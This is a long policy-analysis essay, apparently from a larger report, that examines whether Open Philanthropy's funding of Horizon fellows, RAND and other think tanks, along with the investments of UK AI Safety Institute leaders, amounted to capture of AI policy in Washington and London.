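On October 13, 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed with Josh Hawley that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

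Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent since, because the number was "in flux". Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

Bordelon also found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that described whom the fellowship would consider and mentioned candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". By October 2023 that wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Both organisations told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for beliefs about long-term risk.

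The document does not quite contradict them. It also stated that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to share a particular worldview. Someone can also be interested in a risk without believing a forecast about it. But a fellowship that describes itself in those terms will attract people who worry about catastrophe, whether or not it screens for them. Effective altruists evidently still saw it as a route for such people in 2025. That year, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on the movement's own website, filed the programme under "Global catastrophic risks".

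An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" and educating members of Congress as examples of the fellows' work. Photographs from the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September 2023, a closed meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers, showed at least two Horizon fellows in the room, who worked for Senators Rounds and Heinrich.

### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

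A foundation that worries about extinction would be one kind of funder. A foundation with a stake in the companies that might be regulated would be another, and Bordelon's article suggested that Open Philanthropy was both. It reported these connections:

| Connection, as of October 2023 | What the parties said |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, in 2016 | Asana did not respond |
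| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 | Levine: a grant for safety work, with no equity |
| Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI | OpenAI declined to comment |
| Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 | Moskovitz: any returns will go to philanthropy |
| Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors | Levine: he holds no financial interest in Anthropic |
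| Holden Karnofsky, formerly Open Philanthropy's chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president and had once shared a home with its chief executive | Anthropic declined to comment on the record |

These ties are real, but some matter more than others. A grant to OpenAI brings no return if the company prospers, whereas Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic would gain value if Anthropic did. His promise to give the proceeds away removes the motive of personal enrichment, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still leave his foundation with more to spend on the causes he cares about. Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's AI policy specialist, had a legal duty to a frontier lab because he sat on its board. Any foundation that pays for congressional staff would have trouble explaining that arrangement, even if the people involved were honourable.

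The money could corrupt a fellow's advice only if Anthropic's interests influenced Moskovitz, then Open Philanthropy, then Horizon, and finally a fellow whose work was assigned by a Senate office's chief of staff. The fellow in Blumenthal's office had a more direct tie to the industry, having just left OpenAI. When the Chronicle asked about fellows from big AI companies, Zwetsloot said that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they have seen there. That is plausible, and later resignations from the labs support it, but there was still the appearance of a conflict in an office that was drafting rules for OpenAI.

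It is also unclear which policies would have served the labs, because their leaders disagreed about licensing. Altman had asked Congress for it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A fellow who promoted licensing would have sided with Altman against Clark, though Open Philanthropy had connections to both of their companies.

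### Objections and replies

Tim Stretton, who runs POGO's work on congressional oversight, thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or brief members on subjects from which their backers might gain. Bordelon quoted him as saying "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress" and calling this a conflict of interest. The bracketed word "industry" is an editorial addition in the article. The addition matters because a foundation paid for the fellows, and whether it represented the industry was in dispute.

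Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that its fellows hold varied views on existential risk, and that Horizon does not direct anyone to a particular office. His answer addresses the suspicion that Horizon gives its fellows orders, but not Stretton's point about what the funder wants. Open Philanthropy openly wanted Washington to take catastrophic AI risk more seriously. That alone would bar the fellows it funded from working on AI under a broad reading of the Senate's rule, while under a narrow reading only Moskovitz's Anthropic stake would matter. Bordelon did not report that either chamber's ethics committee had ruled on the question.

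David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that routing the money through an intermediary, Horizon, looked like an attempt to mask its source. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, getting a nominally separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Levine replied that Horizon's founders had been consultants to Open Philanthropy only until they could set up their own legal entity. Even during that period, he said, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He and Zwetsloot also pointed out that other organisations fund technology fellows in Congress.

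"Mask" seems too strong a word, since Horizon's website published its fellows' placements and disclosed that Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI. But Skaggs's comparison with AIPAC is good because it removes AI from the argument. Most people who are unconcerned about Horizon can think of a donor whose fellows they would not want in a senator's office.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had attended the September forum, complained that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. A spokesman for RAND, which also received Open Philanthropy money, replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

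Her second complaint was that licensing would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Levine claimed instead that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help start-ups that build less dangerous systems. They may both have been right, but about different firms. A start-up that never trains a frontier model would not need a licence and would gain a slight advantage, while a challenger trying to catch up with OpenAI would need one when money was tightest.

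Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the fear of cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He worried that lawmakers would absorb it without knowing about the interests behind it, which he described as "all kind of hidden". He also thought that Congress gives a technology issue one short burst of attention, so whoever chooses the subject largely decides the outcome. This argument is stronger than the claim that fellows secretly write bills, because it requires only that fellows help decide what a senator reads about first.

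The offices mostly said that the elected member was in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson called him "the decider" and said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Rounds's office did not respond. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made independent decisions but would not say whether the fellow from OpenAI was helping with the licensing plan.

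### What the evidence supported

Bordelon had good evidence for the funding, the placements, the 2022 wording and two fellows' attendance at the forum. The claim that fellows were steering bills towards existential risk was an inference. Bordelon wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", citing the photographs and a general job description from the funder's website, but did not identify a clause, amendment or hearing that a Horizon fellow had influenced.

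The pattern of placements doesn't show that fellows changed anyone's opinions. Senators who plan to legislate on AI are the most likely to want an AI fellow, and a fellow who cares about AI policy will want to work for them, so fellows would have ended up with Schumer's three lieutenants even if they had no influence.

The charge meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Open Philanthropy acted, and it intended Washington to pay more attention to catastrophic risk, but nothing in Bordelon's article shows that it intended to enrich OpenAI or Anthropic. People also disagreed from the start about what served the public interest. Raji thought shifting attention towards extinction would harm the public, while Levine's employer thought it would protect them.

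The test also requires a shift in policy, which is the hardest part to find in Open Philanthropy's case. By 2024 Congress had not passed a licensing law, and momentum was against one. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later Politico report, described a loose campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch against the people warning of catastrophe. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now co-chaired the House's AI task force and told Politico that fear was not a sufficient basis for legislation.

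That conclusion applies only to bills. Influence over briefings, hearing topics and senators' questions would be harder to detect, and it could exist even if a bill failed. A researcher with access could compare drafts from before and after a fellow arrived, or compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. With so few placements, the second comparison would be suggestive at best.

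Commentators responded to the story without waiting for that kind of evidence. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Lazzaro took this as a sign that "Silicon Valley forces" were swaying officials from the inside, and as a reason to understand the commercial motives behind AI rules. Within a short time, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, had instead tied the fellows to the left, introducing the same facts as the work of a "left-wing billionaire-backed" philanthropy.

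Some effective altruists were less defensive than others. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the movement's forum, the first poster complained about the article's insinuations of "shadowy tendrils". A commenter conceded in reply that funders who seek influence inside AI companies were worth discussing.

### Money or message

One way to find out what bothered the critics is to look at fellows who took similar money and carried a different message.

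POGO had been complaining about fellows for years before Horizon existed. Its clearest case was Benjamin Reinke, a fellow whom the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee in 2016. Reinke wrote on the society's blog that he had been able to work on an energy bill and several of its amendments. The society lobbied for provisions that senators added to that bill, and Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name when it passed the Senate. POGO called this an apparent conflict but did not accuse the society of deliberately manipulating legislation. This little-remembered case is much stronger than Bordelon's evidence about Horizon, because it connects a named fellow to a named bill that his sponsor wanted.

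The disclosure rules were failing too. POGO examined 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 listed in the alumni directory of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which helps scientific and industry groups place fellows. Only 30% of the fellows had filed both required ethics forms. During the pandemic, Stretton told a House committee in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* that the House kept no records of its fellows. He also described a fellow who had named AAAS as the payer when the money came from an engineers' industry group. His objection to Horizon in 2023 was the same one he already had to other fellowship programs.

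Venkatasubramanian also saw a precedent for Open Philanthropy's network in the one that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had built in Washington, calling it "the same playbook". Politico had reported in 2022 on Schmidt's funding of government science posts. His case suggests that a billionaire who pays for public jobs will attract suspicion even without a link to effective altruism.

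In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies had funded AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Congress. On paper this is a worse conflict than Horizon's, because the Senate's rule mainly concerns companies and industries, and a technology company's interest in an AI bill is more direct than one traced through a foundation and a marriage. The report also weakens the defence that Levine and Zwetsloot had offered two months earlier, when they cited AAAS as evidence that Horizon's practice was normal. They were right that it was normal, but given AAAS's reported funding, that was not very reassuring.

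TechCongress, the other programme they cited, has attracted much less hostility. Its founder started it after struggling, as a congressional aide in 2013, to advise a member on a cybersecurity vote. TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) repeated the Washington saying that "personnel is policy", which Horizon's critics also believe. The programme had placed 123 fellows by the time of TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. For the group that started in January 2026, it sought equal numbers for Democratic and Republican offices, according to WISP's *Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. TechCongress even ran a one-off AI Safety Fellowship, as a staff member recalls in TechCongress' *Meet the Fellows*. Unlike Horizon, it has no founding patron with a single well-known cause and a friend on Anthropic's board.

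The critics had different objections. Stretton objected to the funding, and would presumably have objected just as much if a foundation that campaigned against algorithmic discrimination had paid for fellows to work on that issue. Raji objected mainly to the message. She complained that the network was "so homogenous in their ideology", and she would still have thought the fellows were directing Congress to the wrong problems if Congress had paid their salaries itself. Groups that shared her priorities, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, had held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September, with far less money behind them. Her criticism is legitimate in a dispute over priorities, but it is a different charge from capture, and Bordelon's article conflated the two.

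### Horizon since 2023

The controversy did not shrink the programme. Horizon reported more than 100 fellows and alumni in its call for 2027 fellows, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Pay had risen to $130,000, and a new grade of senior fellows, who would typically lead projects and advise senior decision-makers, would earn at least $190,000. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. More than 90% of alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

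That last figure is the programme's main selling point, but a suspicious reader would also single it out. A fellowship ends after a year or two and the rules about sponsors then stop applying, so a former fellow on the public payroll no longer has a funder to disclose.

The Washington Examiner took up the story again in November 2025, from the right. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the Defense and Commerce Departments, the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. This time the complaint was about export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists favour as a way to keep the best hardware from China.

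The Examiner had Horizon's own profiles of its fellows, which Bordelon lacked. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". Another had researched export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers them. Both had then received offers to stay in government. If the bureau had taken its fellow under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and then made the offer itself, the offer would have gone against OPM's guidance, but the Examiner did not say which legal route the bureau had used or who made the offer.

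The newspaper's main example was weaker. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had contributed to the bill. Effective altruism isn't needed to explain Republican concern about China, and Banks had already written letters with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about Nvidia's dealings with China, though he was hosting the fellow then too. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. Horizon repeated that it took no policy positions and that the host office decided what fellows worked on.

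In 2023 critics warned that Horizon's fellows would help AI companies by promoting licences. In 2025 the fellows were suspected of helping to restrict chip sales, which would hurt Nvidia, one of the richest companies in AI and the main supplier to much of the industry. The Examiner's article about the restrictions still reprinted Stretton's line about the AI industry inserting its staffers into Congress. Tougher export controls fit the aims of donors who fear catastrophe, but they are poor evidence that the fellows work for AI companies.

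Horizon's funding has grown and become, in some ways, harder to follow. In 2023 it told the Chronicle that it had other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and that it refused money from donors who appeared to want specific policy outcomes. But the Examiner reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year, more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

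For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, in which a person gives money to a charity and later recommends where the charity should send it. The filing names the charity but not the person. Horizon states that it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). That policy would not exclude someone who had made a fortune from AI shares and gave through such a fund, though there is no evidence that this has happened. Outsiders cannot check, and Skaggs had asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

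Horizon has since funded the programmes it cited as comparable. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. The grants may be ordinary generosity between organisations with the same goal, but they make the programmes less useful as independent comparisons.

Congress could easily settle part of the dispute. Stretton had proposed that the House require the same reports as the Senate, that both chambers put them online, and that former fellows wait a year before lobbying the office they had served. He also wanted sponsors to follow the rules POGO used when it ran its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019. POGO published each fellow's stipend, barred fellows from work that would benefit POGO, and limited its contact with them to matters like pay and administration. Some fellows had to sell assets or recuse themselves.

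The ethics guidance that the two chambers had online in August 2026 still required only limited disclosure of who funds fellows. A senator who hosts a fellow must report the organisation that pays the fellow, but POGO found no requirement for a fellowship programme to reveal its own funders. The House manual asks only that a fellow's sponsor be willing to acknowledge its sponsorship in writing.

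## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

In December 2023 Bordelon published a second investigation, about the RAND Corporation, a think tank that took Open Philanthropy's money and hosted some of Horizon's fellows. In his first, he had not connected a Horizon fellow to a particular clause of a bill, but RAND staff had helped write the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

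RAND has done research for the US government since the 1940s. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, it took in $469.7 million in its 2025 fiscal year, about three-quarters of it from American government agencies and less than 1% from companies. The suspicion concerned a small part of the budget and the man who decided how to spend it.

### Jason Matheny and Open Philanthropy's gifts

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. The three gifts total $26 million, about 6% of RAND's 2025 revenue. Open Philanthropy, however, put the biosecurity gift at $14 million.

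The terms of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND matter more than their share of RAND's funding. Most of RAND's clients commission particular projects, but Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, spend its gifts at his discretion. He put the gifts for AI work into policy training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China and a fund for research on emerging technology.

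Matheny was a prominent effective altruist with a long government career. He had run IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, also lists posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office, which he held between March 2021 and June 2022. Open Philanthropy cited this record as a reason for the April gift, which suggests it was backing someone whose views it already liked and did not need to change.

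In September 2023 Matheny also became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial interest in the company but can elect and remove some of its directors, rising to a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. The board still included Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, who had recommended the April gift to RAND and would recommend the October one.

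### Jeff Alstott's licensing proposal

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked with Matheny in the White House. On April 19, 2023, he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Its aim was to "constrain the proliferation" of the most capable systems. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He added that it was not a RAND report, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet.

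RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was not yet final. People circulate drafts privately, and sending one to Congress is not improper. But the plan was evidently final enough to show to 40 staffers, and anyone who wanted to object to it could not have known it existed.

Matheny openly argued for licensing, both to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. In September, Alstott also testified publicly, telling a Senate subcommittee about AI's potential to help people build biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony, including Alstott's, "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

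### What RAND contributed to the order

In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny demanding an account of RAND's role. His letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, summarises Bordelon's December article. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND was helping the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had gone further and supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety and security.

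Cruz added that the order adopted all six recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony. The testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), is public, so anyone can compare it with the order.

| Alstott's proposals, September 2023 | Biden's order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Operators of large computing clusters report them and check who is running very large computations | Companies report large clusters; cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models |
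| Developers must secure models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations report their security measures |
| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their safety test results; no power to hold models back |
| Companies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No general equivalent |
| Gene synthesis firms check customers and screen orders (two proposals) | Screening standards, enforced mainly through federal research funding |

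Cruz exaggerated, but the order does resemble RAND's proposals. The training threshold is the best evidence of influence, because many people wanted large training runs reported but fewer would have chosen the same number. It isn't conclusive, since Alstott chose a figure several times larger than any existing system had used, and 10^26 was the obvious round number above what models had used at the time.

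The largest difference is that Biden's order required a company to tell the government what it was building, but not to get a licence to build it. Alstott had compared his safety reviews to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, which can stop a launch.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, has separate principles on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, so catastrophic risk did not crowd out everything else in the way Raji had feared it would in Congress. The passage closest to the concerns of effective altruists defines a class of models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce or by evading human control through deception.

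### Georgetown and the Center for a New American Security

Other think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy gave similar advice. Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. The grants made up almost all of its funding. CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, testified beside Alstott that September. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. The chief executive of CNAS, Richard Fontaine, later joined the same trust as Matheny, according to the trust's announcement on Anthropic's website.

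CSET replied that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. CNAS said that it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources. Both answers may be true, but a senator who heard similar warnings from RAND, CSET and CNAS might still have counted them as three independent opinions, even though a single foundation had helped decide which experts in Washington had the time and staff to form an opinion.

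Critics were still examining these ties in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic subsequently urged the Trump administration to keep. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so the public paid for his work, unlike that of a Horizon fellow. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

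### The House Science Committee's letter

The order gave new work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the institute's plans to fund outside research. They wanted to know how NIST would choose and oversee the recipients, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). The signers were three Republicans and three Democrats, led by the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

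*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, another Politico report, explains why the lawmakers were annoyed. Lucas's spokeswoman said NIST told committee staff on November 2, three days after Biden signed the order, that it intended to fund two outside groups, with no sign of a competition or a public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

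The letter did not name the two groups. It said that outside work on AI safety often hid "behind secrecy" and offered no evidence for its claims. A footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. Two unnamed people told Politico that RAND was one of the intended recipients. If they were right, RAND had helped write the order that created the work and then stood to be paid for some of it, which would look bad for any contractor, whatever its views on extinction.

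The same two people said the committee was also worried about RAND's link to Open Philanthropy. The parts of the letter that Politico quoted are about open competition and scientific quality, and only the anonymous sources mentioned the donors. One of those sources worked on AI policy for a major technology company, which might have its own reasons to keep RAND away from a body that would test its models.

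NIST answered that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. It would not say whether it had told the committee about RAND. On December 19 it asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models. It was unclear whether the letter had prompted this request, according to a *Wired* article that AIPressRoom reposted.

### RAND's defence

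Hiday said that RAND has strict guidelines to stop any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the 2023 gifts had no bearing on its recommendations about AI. RAND's *Research Integrity* lists the main safeguards: staff training, screening of projects for conflicts, mandatory disclosure, and publication of who paid for each piece of published research.

These rules are probably as good as those of most think tanks, but several are designed for published research, and RAND's influence in 2023 came mostly through other channels. Alstott's licensing plan was explicitly not a RAND report. A footnote in his Senate testimony stated that it was not a research publication, and the testimony did not mention Open Philanthropy. Drafts for the White House would not normally be published either.

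What RAND's staff have said since is better evidence of independence. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reported that at a RAND discussion in 2024, two RAND experts, including Alstott, thought AI threatened humanity's future and two did not. Another RAND scientist wrote in Scientific American that his team had been sceptical of extinction forecasts as a guide to policy. If a funder controlled RAND's conclusions, the staff would presumably have agreed more. However, the White House took drafts from Alstott, and the sceptics' views could have balanced his only if somebody at the White House had asked for them.

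Hiday said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". This answers the charge that he could profit from a rule that favoured Anthropic, but it doesn't address divided loyalties. As a trustee, Matheny had a duty to see that Anthropic pursued its mission while his staff were helping to write rules for Anthropic and its competitors. Federal conflict-of-interest law binds executive-branch employees, and he was no longer one, so it was up to him and RAND to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

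Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023, after about three months. Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, was that he wanted to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work. Those conflicts were just as foreseeable when he joined in September. Leaving also did little for his reputation. In a letter nine months later, Cruz still described him as a trustee and wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies".

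### Why a match does not show capture

The RAND case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than the Horizon case did, because policy changed and named people had worked on the text. But nobody has shown a link between the donor and the drafts. No one has produced a request from Open Philanthropy about the order, or identified a provision that RAND's staff wrote against their own judgement.

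Matheny and Alstott had worked on technology and national security in the same White House a year or two earlier. Former colleagues may have asked for drafts because they already agreed with the two men, in which case the order would resemble RAND's advice even if RAND changed nobody's mind. Officials short of technical staff also need wording from outside, and Biden's officials could reject whatever they disliked. They evidently rejected the proposed power to hold back unsafe models.

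It is also unclear what the AI companies gained from the order. Cruz argued that it protected established firms, but its reporting duties fell on whoever trained the largest models, and Anthropic was likely to be among them. If the real beneficiary was a foundation that wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe, a critic would have to show that the public wanted something else. The money probably mattered in a more ordinary way, by giving people with Matheny's and Alstott's views more staff and time than those who disagreed with them.

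President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Open Philanthropy continued to support RAND, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million that May.

Some of the 2023 order's ideas returned without the help of RAND's allies in the White House, under an administration that few people would suspect of favouring effective altruists. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and concentrates on cyberattacks, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks the new order gives to agencies resemble those in the 2023 order, which Trump had revoked.

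## Funders, investors and the UK AI Safety Institute

Horizon's fellows and RAND's researchers advised the US government while others paid them. Britain instead set up a public body for this work, with an initial £100 million of government money. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, often before their release. Because the state funded the work, critics looked for outside influence in the careers and investments of the people doing it.

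### Who changed Sunak's mind

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper that favoured light regulation of AI. By the summer it was preparing the first global summit on AI safety, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November. Laurie Clarke connected the change to Silicon Valley and effective altruism in a September 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*.

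The taskforce's recruitment gave that argument some support. Within 11 weeks, Computer Weekly reported, it had hired people who had worked at Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and others from three research groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had given grants to all three. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. In 2023, however, most people who understood frontier models had worked for a lab or for a research group that depended on the same few donors.

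Lab executives also had more direct access to Sunak. Demis Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Hassabis was also the guest at a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Keir Starmer's new Labour government, short of money and ideas for growth, committed itself to AI. If his access amounts to capture, it helped to produce both Sunak's safety summit and Starmer's growth plan.

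Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) made the polemical version of Clarke's argument. It declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. Donors had certainly helped to build the research groups from which the taskforce hired. But Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the donors' efforts caused Sunak's change of policy. ChatGPT's success and the labs' warnings could have caused it without them.

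### Hogarth's investments

Two months before he was appointed to oversee AI testing, Hogarth warned of AGI in a *Financial Times* essay called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He was also a founder of the venture capital firm Plural and owned shares in several AI companies.

In its press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government presented Hogarth's "connections across the AI sector" as a qualification. It stated in a note at the end that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, but did not name the companies.

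The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, kept a register of his investments. The February 2025 version, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department had not judged it to be in scope.

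The strictest part of the agreement required Hogarth to sell at the June 2023 value, whenever the sale took place, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job. This probably cost him a lot of money, because Anthropic's value rose enormously in the following years. The sales also dealt with a less obvious conflict of interest, since Lakera sells security tools for AI, and alarm about AI helps that kind of business even if it hurts the labs.

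Hogarth agreed as well to stand aside from procurement decisions about companies in which he had an interest, and to keep what he learned as chair from his outside contacts. However, the arrangements left several gaps:

- He stayed at Plural. He recused himself from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, but could keep an indirect interest in them as a passive minority investor in a fund.
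- DSIT did not publish the size of his holdings, the dates of the sales, or the names of all the companies it had judged to be out of scope. His wife's investments are also unnamed.
- The agreement dealt mainly with money. Hogarth's friendships and professional loyalties in the AI industry remained, and the government had hired him partly because he had them.

The last gap is the kind of influence that Kwak described, which selling shares could not have removed. But the government gave a good answer to the narrower question of whether Hogarth stood to gain from Anthropic's success while his staff tested its models.

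### Clifford's many roles

Matt Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, held more government posts and more shares than Hogarth. He organised the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science. Giving evidence to a UK Parliament committee, he agreed with an MP's description of the summit job as a limited tour of duty. The day after that job ended he joined the AI Safety Institute's advisory board. In 2024 he led the review behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan, Starmer's programme for expanding AI in Britain, and in January 2025 he became Starmer's adviser on carrying it out.

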